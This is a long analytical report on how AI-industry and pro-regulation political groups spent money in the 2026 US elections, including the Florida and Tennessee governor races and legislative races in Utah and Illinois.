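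Gottheimer's name on that letter shows how far apart the pro-regulation groups were. Public First Action ran ads praising him that same spring. It saw a Democrat whom the industry also liked as someone to encourage, while the letter's signers objected to accepting the industry's endorsement at all.

Thomas answered the criticism of Guardrails in general terms. She told Axios the election would test whether candidates who take AI industry money and "oppose real regulation" lose, and whether people clearly understand that as a central reason they lost. She also argued that Republican leaders and the Trump administration disagreed with most Americans on AI, and that Democrats should boldly take the opportunity this gave them.

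Her test has two parts, and the dispute over Gomez is about the second, whether he opposed regulation. Leading the Future did support him, but BOLD PAC disputes that he opposed regulation, and Thomas's general remarks do not settle that. If Guardrails treats industry support alone as grounds for an attack, it will sometimes oppose people who would vote for the rules it wants. But Democrats with good records can keep the industry's support without being attacked if Guardrails spares all of them.

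The warning about electing Republicans does not fit this race, because no Republican could have won the seat. California sends the top two primary finishers to the general election regardless of party, and Gomez's opponent in November was Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. The warning would have more force if Guardrails attacked a Democrat in a closely divided district, and the October letter contained no promise to spare such candidates.

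Leading the Future responded to the spending by safety advocates by saying that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition. The group has an interest in discouraging attacks on its candidates, but the 60-vote threshold is a real constraint, and Public First works in both parties for much the same reason.

Guardrails' supporters can reply that a broad coalition is of little use if the industry helps choose its terms. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that members of the Democratic commission drafting the plan received outsized support from industry super PACs. This does not prove that the support changed anyone's position, but it explains why activists who want strict rules would see the industry's Democratic allies as a problem to deal with before the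 party settles on a policy.

### Tomorrow Together

Tomorrow Together avoided this dispute by attacking only Republicans. Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy launched the super PAC in September 2026. Flaherty ran digital strategy for President Joe Biden and later worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Ganapathy is a former communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders.

Its first campaign, announced on October 13, put $4 million into ads against four House Republicans in close races: Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Tom Barrett of Michigan. All four had backed the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. Ten days later the group moved into Senate races with $2.5 million in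 ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026).

Those two campaigns total $6.5 million, more than half of what Guardrails had raised by then. The money went to six federal races and no state races, but the House campaign was still about state power, because it asked voters to punish members of Congress for trying to stop states from regulating AI. That charge is slightly simplified, because the moratorium was part of a larger tax bill, and House Republicans who wanted the tax cuts had to accept it. The moratorium's defenders also argued that conflicting state rules would hold the technology back.

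The founders justified the strategy with their own survey, which found that bans on state AI rules were even less popular than data center construction. Ganapathy called it an "80-20 issue." A group that commissions a poll to support its own campaign has reason to publish the most favorable result. But David Shor, a Democratic analyst at Blue Rose Research, also saw AI moving from a niche subject to one ordinary people talk about, and pointed to a sharp rise in fears of catastrophic harm.

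Flaherty and Ganapathy also wanted to persuade fellow Democrats that opposing the technology companies was good politics. Some of the party's largest donors had funded industry-backed super PACs. Flaherty described the ads as partly an experiment. Close races were the natural place to test the message, and most AI money was going elsewhere. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending on congressional races had gone to contested general elections.

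Less has been reported about who paid for the experiment. Gage describes the combined backers of Guardrails and Tomorrow Together as tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic Party donors. She links the tech workers and unions specifically to Guardrails, which suggests that Tomorrow Together's money came mainly from Democratic donors, but she doesn't name any of those donors. Tomorrow Together must identify them in its FEC reports, but a group that starts in September can spend much of its money before voters can study those reports.

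### You Can Push Back and the problem of classing Chris Larsen

You Can Push Back is the super PAC of Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. It supported Bores, as Public First and Guardrails did, and Gage counts it as an ally of the Public First network. By mid-June, Larsen had spent $3.5 million to help Bores, Wimbish reported. That was 14 times the size of Guardrails' first ad buy. Bores's race was federal, and Gage lists no state race for the group.

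Larsen is hard to classify as either industry or pro-regulation. He is an investor in Anthropic and funds Grow California, a pro-business group that spends on that state's legislative races. Campaign Legal Center defines "Big AI" as the companies, executives and investors with a deep stake in profiting from the technology, which would include an Anthropic investor whatever rules he supports. But the aims of the candidate he spent the most to help in this contest place him on the pro-regulation side.

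The committees Larsen funds are better classified by what each campaigns for than by their donor. On that basis, You Can Push Back is a pro-regulation group and Grow California is a business group. Counting all of Larsen's money as pro-regulation would include state spending that had a different purpose, and would make the pro-regulation side look much more active in the states than it was.

Larsen has a financial interest in AI regulation. As an investor in Anthropic, he could gain or lose from stricter rules in the same ways as the company.

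Two other organizations played smaller parts in the campaign. Dream NYC, another ally of Public First, drew on employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Who Decides, which Gage places with the populists, organizes people around AI policy and does not spend on candidates, so it had no election targets at either level. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, reports that after losing his primary, Bores wanted Democrats to agree on an approach to AI and thought the debate was still wide open.

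### Individual donors

Some people who wanted stronger rules donated individually. Curi names two researchers, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their gifts are included in a $48 million estimate for safety groups and individual donors combined. Axios does not divide that figure between state and federal races.

Jacob Eliosoff, who runs the cryptocurrency investment fund Calibrated Markets, told Axios that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising and its support for candidates. He thought the crypto industry's money had too much influence on most candidates' positions in 2024, and he did not want AI companies to repeat that. Eliosoff is also active in New York's effective altruism community. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken AI risk seriously.

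He said he gave because he worried that politicians would stay silent for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity." He supported Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously and well placed to pass regulation. Other donors told Axios that they also feared industry spending would keep candidates from speaking about an unpopular technology, and that neither party loyalty nor a particular policy was their main motive. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, had given a similar reason for his gift to Public First PAC.

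These accounts suggest that Leading the Future helped create its own opposition, because its early show of money brought in donors who might otherwise have stayed out of politics. The evidence is limited to what a few donors said about themselves. Many of them also had older reasons to care about AI risk, and the movement already had money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic, had supported AI safety groups for years.

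The researchers' gifts also make it harder to measure "industry money" by employer. Transformer and Citation Needed both group gifts this way, so a gift from an OpenAI researcher who wants stricter rules appears under the same company name as one from OpenAI's president to Leading the Future.

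## Races for governor in Florida and Tennessee

Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, entered two state races in 2026, for governor of Florida and governor of Tennessee. It supported the Republicans, Representative Byron Donalds in Florida and Senator Marsha Blackburn in Tennessee, and both won in November. Leading the Future was already supporting Donalds, so the two networks, which had taken opposite sides in Alex Bores's run for Congress in New York, both paid for ads promoting him.

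### Florida after DeSantis's AI bills

Term limits kept Governor Ron DeSantis from running again. In the 2026 legislative session, he pushed bills that would have regulated the AI industry and limited the growth of data centers. Halfway through the session, the state House had not held a hearing on them, according to NBC News' *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million*. A source told the network that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, and Taylor Budowich, a former administration official, had contacted state officials to oppose the bills.

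House Speaker Daniel Perez blocked DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights," according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026). Florida did adopt a narrower measure that year meant to keep data centers from raising residents' utility bills.

The industry side could gain more from a friendly next governor than the pro-regulation side could. A governor who agreed with the industry could veto an AI bill even if the House changed its mind, but one who agreed with DeSantis would still have to get a bill through the House, where DeSantis had failed.

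Donalds, a congressman from southwest Florida, had Trump's early endorsement. His main Republican opponents were Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins, the former state House speaker Paul Renner and the investor James Fishback. Susan MacManus, a political scientist at the University of South Florida, said the endorsement and Donalds's name recognition made it hard for the other three to gain support, according to WPTV's *Donalds focuses on affordability as Republican rivals scramble for momentum*.

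### The money behind Donalds

Leading the Future announced in February that it would spend about $5 million to help Donalds. He was the first candidate for governor it had supported, and NBC News described the race as the group's first at the state level. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, said part of the money would pay for a longer effort to educate people about the benefits of AI.

That same month, a political committee called American Mission Florida registered with the state. Its chair was Bill Furst, the property appraiser of Sarasota County, and its listed address was a Staples store in Tallahassee. Leading the Future gave it $3 million on March 4, and the committee soon spent $2 million on pro-Donalds ads, according to WGCU's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026). Florida limits how much people and companies may give to a candidate's campaign,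 but not to a committee like this one.

Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) cites broadcasters' records showing that about $63,000 of the money went to WFLA, a Tampa television station, for 15-second ads from early March to early April. A similar sum paid for 30-second ads on the station over the same weeks. Leading the Future did not answer a question about what had happened to the rest of the $5 million.

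The Miami Herald wrote on June 1 that Donalds had "received at least $5 million" from Leading the Future. But the group's known payments at that point totaled $3 million, and they had gone to a committee that had bought ads.

Public First Action began running its own ads for Donalds in mid-July. By August 17, the day before the Republican primary, each side had spent more than $2 million on ads supporting him, according to figures from the ad analytics firm AdImpact in Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). Public First had thus spent roughly as much in about a month as American Mission Florida had spent on ads in the spring. The two networks were among the top spenders in the race and were outspending Donalds's Republican opponents.

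AdImpact's figures are minimums, so they do not show which side spent more. Neither source gives a final total for the race, because AdImpact's figures stop before the general election campaign and the account of American Mission Florida's finances dates from the spring.

Donalds was well funded without the help. He had raised about $90 million by late July, and the hedge fund founder Ken Griffin was giving him another $10 million, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *Ken Griffin Gives $10M to Byron Donalds' Campaign* (2026). Griffin's contribution was more than twice the two AI networks' combined known ad spending.

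### What Donalds told each side

Both networks said Donalds agreed with them, and he had given each some reason to think so. In private conversations and questionnaires, he endorsed a light-touch federal standard for AI, which is Leading the Future's main goal. His wife, the conservative activist Erika Donalds, said on Fox Business in August that Washington should "get out of the way" so that AI companies could expand quickly. But Insurance Journal also reports that he supported DeSantis's approach privately and publicly, and argued that states had to step in to protect children from AI.

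He made his clearest public statement in Miami on June 1, when he said that states "do need to lead when it comes to setting a regulatory framework" and called this a slight disagreement with Trump. He wanted Florida to let people protect their names, images and likenesses from use in AI-generated content. His reason was that Congress has trouble passing good policy, and he added that he did not want California to lead the way. Asked about the AI Bill of Rights, he did not promise to sign it but said that as governor he would "look at that policy again next year."

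These answers can be reconciled, since a politician can want a federal standard eventually and state laws until Congress passes one. Chris Stewart, who leads Public First's Republican super PAC, described Donalds's view similarly, saying Donalds wanted a role for the states "especially absent the federal government being more urgent."

His two positions conflict even less on child safety. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a preemption bill that would leave state child safety laws alone. Donalds could therefore sign a law protecting children from chatbots and still support overriding Florida's other AI laws. His reported statements don't make clear what he would do about rules on catastrophic risks or incident reports, like those in California and New York, if Congress passed weaker ones.

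His record in Congress was also less favorable to state regulation than his remarks in Miami. In May 2025 he and nearly all other House Republicans voted for the budget package that contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Tomorrow Together later attacked House Republicans over the moratorium while Public First was praising him. By then he was saying that states should lead.

The two networks' ads gave voters very different reasons for their support of Donalds. Leading the Future's ads promoted Trump's endorsement and, like much of the industry's advertising, didn't mention AI. Public First Action's ad praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. Jenkins, citing Politico, also reported that Public First's ads credited him with opposing federal preemption, though Jenkins called that opposition "apparent."

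An ad about Trump's endorsement may win votes in a Republican primary, but it doesn't commit the candidate to anything on AI. Public First at least told voters in its ad that Donalds held a particular position, which could make abandoning that position later a little more awkward for him. This committed him only loosely, because the ad was the group's description of his views and not a pledge from him.

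### How his opponents used the industry's support

Donalds's Republican opponents tried to use his ties to the AI industry against him. Renner said in May that Donalds was "racing to turn Florida into the epicenter of AI infrastructure at any cost." At a state party gathering on June 27, Collins attacked him over money from a pro-AI super PAC, according to Sherman and Putterman (2026), in *Fact-checking Florida Republicans' Sunshine State Showdown*. Donalds did not have to debate because no other candidate had met the party's fundraising and polling requirements, and he did not mention his opponents in his own speech.

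Data centers, which use a lot of water and electricity, were a concrete example of the charge. Donalds had earlier indicated support for building more of them, saying that "Florida should lead" on AI. In March the DeSoto County Commission approved a data center outside Arcadia, with a 1.3-million-gallon water tank, despite local opposition. WGCU reported that residents worried about the water supply and the effect on a rural community.

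By July Donalds was addressing these concerns directly. One of his ads told developers that if they did not protect Floridians and their wallets, "you won't build data centers, period." On July 20 he announced a plan for federal legislation on data centers (Brown, 2026, *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water, electricity*, Associated Press).

Public First's ads started in the same month, but Donalds had begun to change his position earlier. Six weeks before the first ad, while his opponents were attacking him over data centers, he had said that states should lead on AI. Pressure from Republican voters and rivals is a more likely cause of the change than money that had not yet arrived. Public First could then support him for a position he had already taken.

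### Why both networks supported him

The simplest explanation for the donations is that donors want access. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Insurance Journal that interest groups give to candidates they expect to win because they want influence with them afterward. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, said the two sides might disagree on AI policy, "but they agree money gets you in the room."

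The sums fit this explanation, because a couple of million dollars was unlikely to decide a primary for a candidate with $90 million and a large lead. Both networks probably wanted something besides extra votes. Leading the Future's choice of message also fits, since an ad about Trump's endorsement helps the candidate without requiring anything of him.

Leading the Future may also have spent money on Trump's chosen candidate for governor, with ads about Trump's endorsement, to gain goodwill in Washington. NBC News had reported that the White House was unhappy with the group when it launched, partly because former aides to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, were running it. A source said relations had since improved and that the group had tried to work with Trump's outside advisers.

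Seeking access to Donalds explains Public First's timing less well. He was already the favorite in February, when Public First began advertising for other Republicans. It waited until July to support him, after the industry had run ads for him and he had publicly said that states should lead. This timing fits a second explanation, that Public First didn't want Leading the Future to be the only AI group Donalds had reason to thank. Insurance Journal describes the network as spending millions to "neutralize or counteract" its rival's influence.

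This can work even if the candidate promises nothing. A governor with one AI backer loses its support if he signs a bill it opposes. If backers on opposite sides have helped him, he will disappoint one of them whether he signs or vetoes the bill, so he can decide on other grounds.

But Public First does not seem to have followed Leading the Future into every race for governor. Leading the Future spent $800,000 to support Ty Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, who won the Republican primary for governor in August. Jenkins, who reported that spending, mentioned no Public First money in Kansas. In Tennessee, Public First advertised for Blackburn even though there was no known spending by Leading the Future to counter.

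Another reason to praise Donalds was his seat in Congress. He was one of the members featured in Public First Action's $15 million summer project. Praising him for standing up to Washington could show other House Republicans that they might get help if they broke with Trump on preemption. That would have been useful to Public First whoever became governor, because Congress was debating preemption that year.

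Most of the evidence suggests that Leading the Future was seeking access. The timing and content of Public First's ads suggest that it wanted both to offset the industry's support and to publicize a Republican who had disagreed with Trump on state AI laws. Neither network has published an account of its reasoning that would confirm these motives.

Insurance Journal found that the two sides supported the same candidates in a handful of smaller races, including in Oklahoma and New Jersey. In the US House race in Florida's 25th district, Public First supported Scott Singer, a former mayor of Boca Raton, in the Republican primary, while Leading the Future supported the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz.

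One weakness of supporting a rival's candidate is that the candidate can accept help from both sides without choosing between them. Donalds's communications director, Gates McGavick, denied that the money could sway Donalds either way and said the candidate "answers to no one but the people of Florida."

### Who paid for the Florida ads

Insurance Journal identified the group that began spending for Donalds in July as Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, not Defending Our Values PAC, its Republican super PAC. Which group spent the money affects what voters could find out.

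On the industry side, state records showed that American Mission Florida's only funding had come from Leading the Future, which named its own donors in its reports to the FEC. Jewett told WGCU that committees often pass money among themselves to hide who is supporting whom, and called this "a form of political money laundering." In this case, reporters had traced the money to its original donors by the spring.

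On the pro-regulation side, the money can be traced only as far as the nonprofit. AdImpact can measure the group's advertising, and broadcasters' files can show which stations ran it, but neither identifies the donors. If the Donalds ads count as election spending, Anthropic's conditions on its gifts mean that other, undisclosed donors must have paid for them.

Using the super PAC would have made the spending only somewhat more transparent, because its reports would have listed the same nonprofit, Public First Action, as the source of most of its money. But they would also have given the dates and amounts of the super PAC's payments, just as Leading the Future's federal report listed the $3 million it sent to Florida. The public instead had an ad-tracking firm's estimate of Public First's spending.

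### The Florida results

Donalds won the Republican primary on August 18 and faced David Jolly, a former Republican congressman who had become a Democrat, PBS reported. On the evening of November 3, the Associated Press called the general election for Donalds when he led 50.1 to 48.7 percent in the partial count (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*).

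The race was closer than suggested by the latest polls, which had Donalds ahead by 4 to 6 points. It was also far closer than the 2024 presidential contest, in which Trump carried Florida by 13.1 points. Cameron and Commander found that affordability, including the effect of data centers, shaped the race, as did property insurance, taxes and Trump's agenda.

The race involved so many issues that the result does not show whether the industry's support hurt Donalds or Public First's ads helped him. His decision in 2027 on whether to take up the AI Bill of Rights will be a better test of the money's influence.

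### Tennessee: Blackburn and the moratorium

Marsha Blackburn had a stronger claim than Donalds to the support of people who wanted states to keep their AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium from the budget package. Days earlier she had agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate. That version would have exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses, but she withdrew her support because she thought those protections were too weak. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) named her among the candidates Public First Action was supporting and mentioned her opposition to the moratorium.

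The group launched its first ad on February 12, in Tennessee, nearly six months before the Republican primary for governor. The ad supported two federal bills by Blackburn, then a candidate for governor: the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. A governor has no vote on either bill. The focus on legislation suited a nonprofit that presents much of its advertising as policy advocacy, but The Spokesman-Review reported that the group itself announced a campaign "to support" Blackburn.

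Axios did not report what the ad for Blackburn cost. The FEC's records of spending on federal candidates do not cover it, because she was running for state office and the nonprofit paid for the ad. They do cover the ads that Public First's Republican super PAC launched the same week for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was running for federal office. The super PAC reported spending about $250,000 on those ads by the end of March.

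The second bill in the ad makes it harder to see Blackburn simply as a defender of state laws. When she announced it in December 2025, she complained of laws that "have hindered AI innovation" and said she wanted "one federal rulebook for AI." The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the bill would protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. The bill includes the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Axios described the bill as an attempt to write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws.

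Several AI safety groups nevertheless supported it. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published later by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI as supporters. It also lists the Nashville Songwriters Association International and other groups from the creative industries, which are important to Tennessee.

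Public First's support for Blackburn fits its stated position, which accepts preemption if Congress enacts stronger safeguards first. But neither of the group's two candidates for governor firmly opposed federal preemption. Blackburn had stopped a moratorium that offered little in return, and then proposed her own federal rulebook.

### Anthropic's own money in Tennessee

The AI company money on record in Tennessee came from Anthropic. In the last weeks before the primary, it gave $250,000 to the political action committees supporting Blackburn, according to state filings reported in *Rose up to $13M in self-funding, Blackburn PAC gets $250K from Anthropic* (Friedman, 2026). Two committees, the Tennessee Freedom Fund and Team Tennessee, had merged after raising $12 million between them. The Tennessee Freedom Fund was registered in the name of David McIntosh, president of the conservative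 group Club for Growth, according to News From The States.

Anthropic had barred its $40 million for Public First Action from election use, but this separate gift of corporate money went to committees whose purpose was to elect Blackburn.

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic used the ordinary methods of corporate politics while stressing the restrictions on its better-known gifts. In Anthropic's defense, the committees reported the $250,000 under the company's name before the primary, so voters could learn of it, unlike most of the money behind Public First Action. The amount was also much smaller than the $65 million that Meta reportedly planned to spend on state races. Friedman's article includes no explanation from Anthropic for the gift.

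Anthropic gave about 2 percent of the $12 million, though Friedman called it one of the top spenders behind Blackburn. The School Freedom Fund, a group linked to the Club for Growth, gave $4.81 million. Jeff Yass, who also funds the Club for Growth, gave $1 million, and the payday lender Advance Financial gave $800,000.

The largest of those gifts followed a donation by Blackburn herself. In May, she gave $4.8 million from her Senate campaign account to the Club for Growth's main committee, and a Club-linked group then spent nearly the same amount on her behalf, according to News From The States. Tennessee law barred her from spending the Senate money directly on her race for governor.

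Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, also donated $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign. Shultz (2026) found the donation by searching state databases and reported it in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. Shultz links Brown's recent donations to Republicans with Anthropic's efforts to improve its relations with the Trump administration. If this interpretation is right, Brown had a motive for supporting Blackburn that was unrelated to state AI laws.

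### The Tennessee results

Blackburn's main primary opponent was Representative John Rose, who lent his own campaign $13 million. The American Exceptionalism Institute, a dark money group whose donors are unknown, ran ads attacking Blackburn without registering with the state. She won the nomination on August 6. Parks wrote in *Sen. Marsha Blackburn wins GOP nomination for Tennessee governor* (2026) that most people expected her to win easily in November.

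Blackburn won the Tennessee governor's race with 45.5 percent of the vote (Bacallao, 2026, *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect*). She beat the Democrat, Memphis City Council member Jerri Green, by 2.5 points, the closest result in 130 years (Davis, 2026, *Tennessee elects first female governor*). David Hatley, a hot tub businessman running as a conservative independent, lent his campaign nearly $12 million. Two outside groups spent just under $10 million attacking him (News From The States, 2026, *Nearly $10M spent by outside groups attacking independent TN gubernatorial candidate*).

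Public First launched its ad nine months before the election, and Anthropic's $250,000 was one-fortieth of what outside groups spent against Hatley alone. There is no good reason to credit the known AI money with her victory.

Her win is also a setback for people who want Congress to write strong AI rules. Blackburn must resign from the Senate to take office, as the Associated Press noted in *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). The Senate will lose the Republican who led the vote against the moratorium and wrote the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. As governor, she can sign or veto Tennessee's AI bills, but she will have no vote on whether Congress overrides them. Donalds will also lose his vote in Congress when he moves from the House to the governor's office.

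### Other statewide races

Public First had planned to question candidates for governor and attorney general across the country, but the governor's races in Florida and Tennessee are the only statewide races in which it is known to have spent money. No published account shows a pro-regulation group spending on a race for attorney general. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are known to have entered only congressional races.

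Pro-regulation groups' known spending on statewide races totals a little over $2 million in Florida, plus the undisclosed cost of the Tennessee ads. This excludes Anthropic's $250,000, which came from a company and went to committees with no particular focus on AI. By comparison, Public First's super PACs had spent $23.3 million on federal races by October.

There may have been more state spending than this. Jenkins relied on the Tech Oversight Project for his list of states that received most of the AI money in state races. Tennessee is not on that list, although Public First had advertised there in February. The project did not start its library of AI super PAC ads until June. A nonprofit's small purchase in another state could have gone unnoticed in the same way, and finding it would mean searching each state's records separately, as Shultz did to find Brown's $5,300.

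## State legislative races in Utah, Illinois, Texas and California

Technology companies and executives spent millions of dollars in 2026 on races for state legislatures, which write state AI bills. No published account shows a pro-regulation super PAC or nonprofit spending money to counter them in legislative races in Utah, Illinois, Texas or California. In California, labor unions backed the candidates whom tech donors opposed, and the two sides fought mainly over taxes and union power.

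The evidence that pro-regulation groups stayed out of these races is weaker than the evidence of industry spending. Reporters took Meta's spending figures for Illinois and Texas from state filings, but the evidence on pro-regulation groups comes only from press reports and federal trackers.

### How Utah's HB 286 died

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from the Salt Lake City suburbs who wanted to regulate the AI industry, used to work in sales for Google in Silicon Valley. He rose to manage a team that helped companies adopt an early AI model, according to *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026). He came away thinking that large technology companies were worried about making money, "not doing right for the human race." He now works for a cloud computing and AI company in Utah. He and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, also lead an AI task force of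 younger state lawmakers that includes Alex Bores.

Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required AI companies to adopt child safety protocols and disclose risks to the public, and would have protected their whistleblowers. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt testified for it in January, and a House committee passed it unanimously. The White House then called it "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo to the state Senate, and the bill died soon afterward.

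Part of HB 286 would have fit the child safety exception that Trump's December 2025 order proposed, but the sections on risk disclosure and whistleblowers probably would not. The White House called the whole bill unfixable, which gave Fiefia no indication that it would accept a narrower one.

Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials who pressed legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI safety bills, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). They argued that state action was consistent with conservative principles. Safety advocates in Utah also paid for billboards attacking David Sacks, the White House AI czar, but the billboards did not support or oppose a candidate.

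### Fiefia's race against Daniel McCay

Fiefia ran for the state Senate in District 18 that year against the Republican incumbent, Daniel McCay. The two disagreed on AI regulation, and McCay was glad that HB 286 had failed. "It would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business," he told Riccardi. He said that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society, and that he distrusted anyone who tried to scare people into regulating.

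Leading the Future endorsed McCay on April 23 as part of its first group of state legislative candidates, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026). Fiefia made a point of criticizing money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" during the campaign, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Neither article gives an amount that Leading the Future spent on McCay. An endorsement may come with a large advertising budget or no money, so this one does not establish that AI money helped him.

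There is no report of a pro-regulation group helping Fiefia either. He credited his family and more than 100 volunteers, who knocked on doors, made calls and handed out yard signs.

Both national networks spent money in Utah that June, but on congressional primaries, where Deseret News counted more than $1.3 million. Public First's Defending Our Values PAC spent nearly $880,000 to support Representative Celeste Maloy, and Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate reserved $450,000 in television ads for Ben McAdams. In early June, Citation Needed's *Utah* page showed AI and cryptocurrency committees spending in only one Utah race. The total, $879,000, matches the spending in support of Maloy, though federal data would not show money spent only on Fiefia's state race.

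Public First's absence from this race is surprising. Chris Stewart, the former Utah congressman who runs its Republican super PAC, told Deseret News that he was "disappointed" by the White House's move against the state's bill. Fiefia had sponsored that bill, refused to back down, and was running against a senator whom Leading the Future had endorsed. Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress, and she had been a go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House after the bill failed. Stewart said his group interviewed her about AI as it would any other candidate. He also said the group's purpose was to advocate for guidance "from the federal government," which may explain why it spent its Utah money on a congressional race.

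Fiefia won the June 23 primary decisively, but AI was only one of several issues that hurt McCay. In the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay blamed high gas and grocery prices, rising property taxes, and his own sponsorship of about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district. Spencer Stokes, a veteran lobbyist, thought McCay had lost some conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. Two other prominent Republican legislators also lost that night, including the Senate president, Stuart Adams, who had helped approve an unpopular data center.

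Fiefia said he heard most often about affordability, growth and protecting children online. The last, which he said "will always resonate with Utahns," was close to his work on AI. His win shows that a Republican could defy the Trump administration on AI and still beat an incumbent in a Republican primary, but it is much weaker evidence that his position on AI won him the seat.

After the primary, he told Axios that he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate, where HB 286 had died. In November he beat the Democrat, A. Dane Anderson, by about 55 to 45 percent in preliminary results, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*.

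### Why a legislative seat is cheap to influence

Meta planned to spend its reported $65 million through four super PACs. Two of them, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, were new in 2026. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, which summarizes a New York Times report, attributes the plan to Meta's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws and notes that modest sums can have a large effect in state races.

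Most legislative districts have far fewer voters than a congressional district or a whole state, so reaching them all by mail or phone costs less. Many districts are also safe for one party, and the winner of that party's low-turnout primary is almost certain to take the seat. A committee can therefore concentrate on a few thousand likely primary voters.

Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 on four legislative candidates in Illinois, an average of $187,500 each. If one of these candidates and her opponent each had $200,000 for the primary, the committee's ads would give her side almost twice as much money as her opponent's. In the Florida governor's race, the same $187,500 would have added only about 0.2 percent to Byron Donalds's $90 million.

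Campaign budgets vary widely from state to state, and a dollar spent by a committee may help a candidate less than a dollar of her own, because the committee cannot plan its ads with her. But small sums attract attention in state legislative races. In Utah, Deseret News devoted a story to a $100,000 outside campaign against Adams, *Inside the $100K 'hardcore conservative' campaign to oust Utah's Senate president* (2026). Public First's Republican super PAC spent enough on Maloy to pay for eight campaigns of that size.

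The two largest AI networks spent $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, by Sledge's count. At Meta's average per race in Illinois, that would have paid for 113 legislative races, nearly one for each of the 118 seats in the Illinois House.

### Illinois: one win for Meta in four races

Making Our Tomorrow backed four candidates in Illinois's March 17 Democratic legislative primaries. Only Paul Kendrick, who was running for a Chicago seat, won. Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and incumbent State Representative Jaime Andrade lost.

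The $750,000 figure comes from IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, an Illinois public radio review of the primary. Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground* gives a figure of more than $560,000, based on Illinois State Board of Elections data. The articles may have used filings from different dates.

The defeats of three Meta-backed candidates do not clearly show that voters rejected AI money. All three had also received help from American Future PAC, a committee funded by the sports-betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel. That committee spent more than $2.5 million in ten legislative races and won all but those three. The three may have been weak candidates whom no amount of outside money would have saved. With only four races, one or two bad choices can also make a strategy look much worse than it was.

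The races were not clearly about AI either. None of the four candidates had led efforts especially friendly or unfriendly to AI companies. Advocates told Transformer that Meta was more interested in how the candidates would vote on Governor JB Pritzker's proposals, which included a two-year halt to tax incentives for data centers and several rules for social media. Data centers are part of the AI business, but the social media rules would affect Meta even if it did not build AI. Counting all the money as spending against AI regulation would therefore overstate how much of it concerned AI.

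Opposing candidates called attention to Meta's money during the campaign, and some candidates tried to distance themselves from technology donors. Such responses require little money and are available to any candidate whose opponent has received the industry's help, which may be one reason outside groups saw no need to step in.

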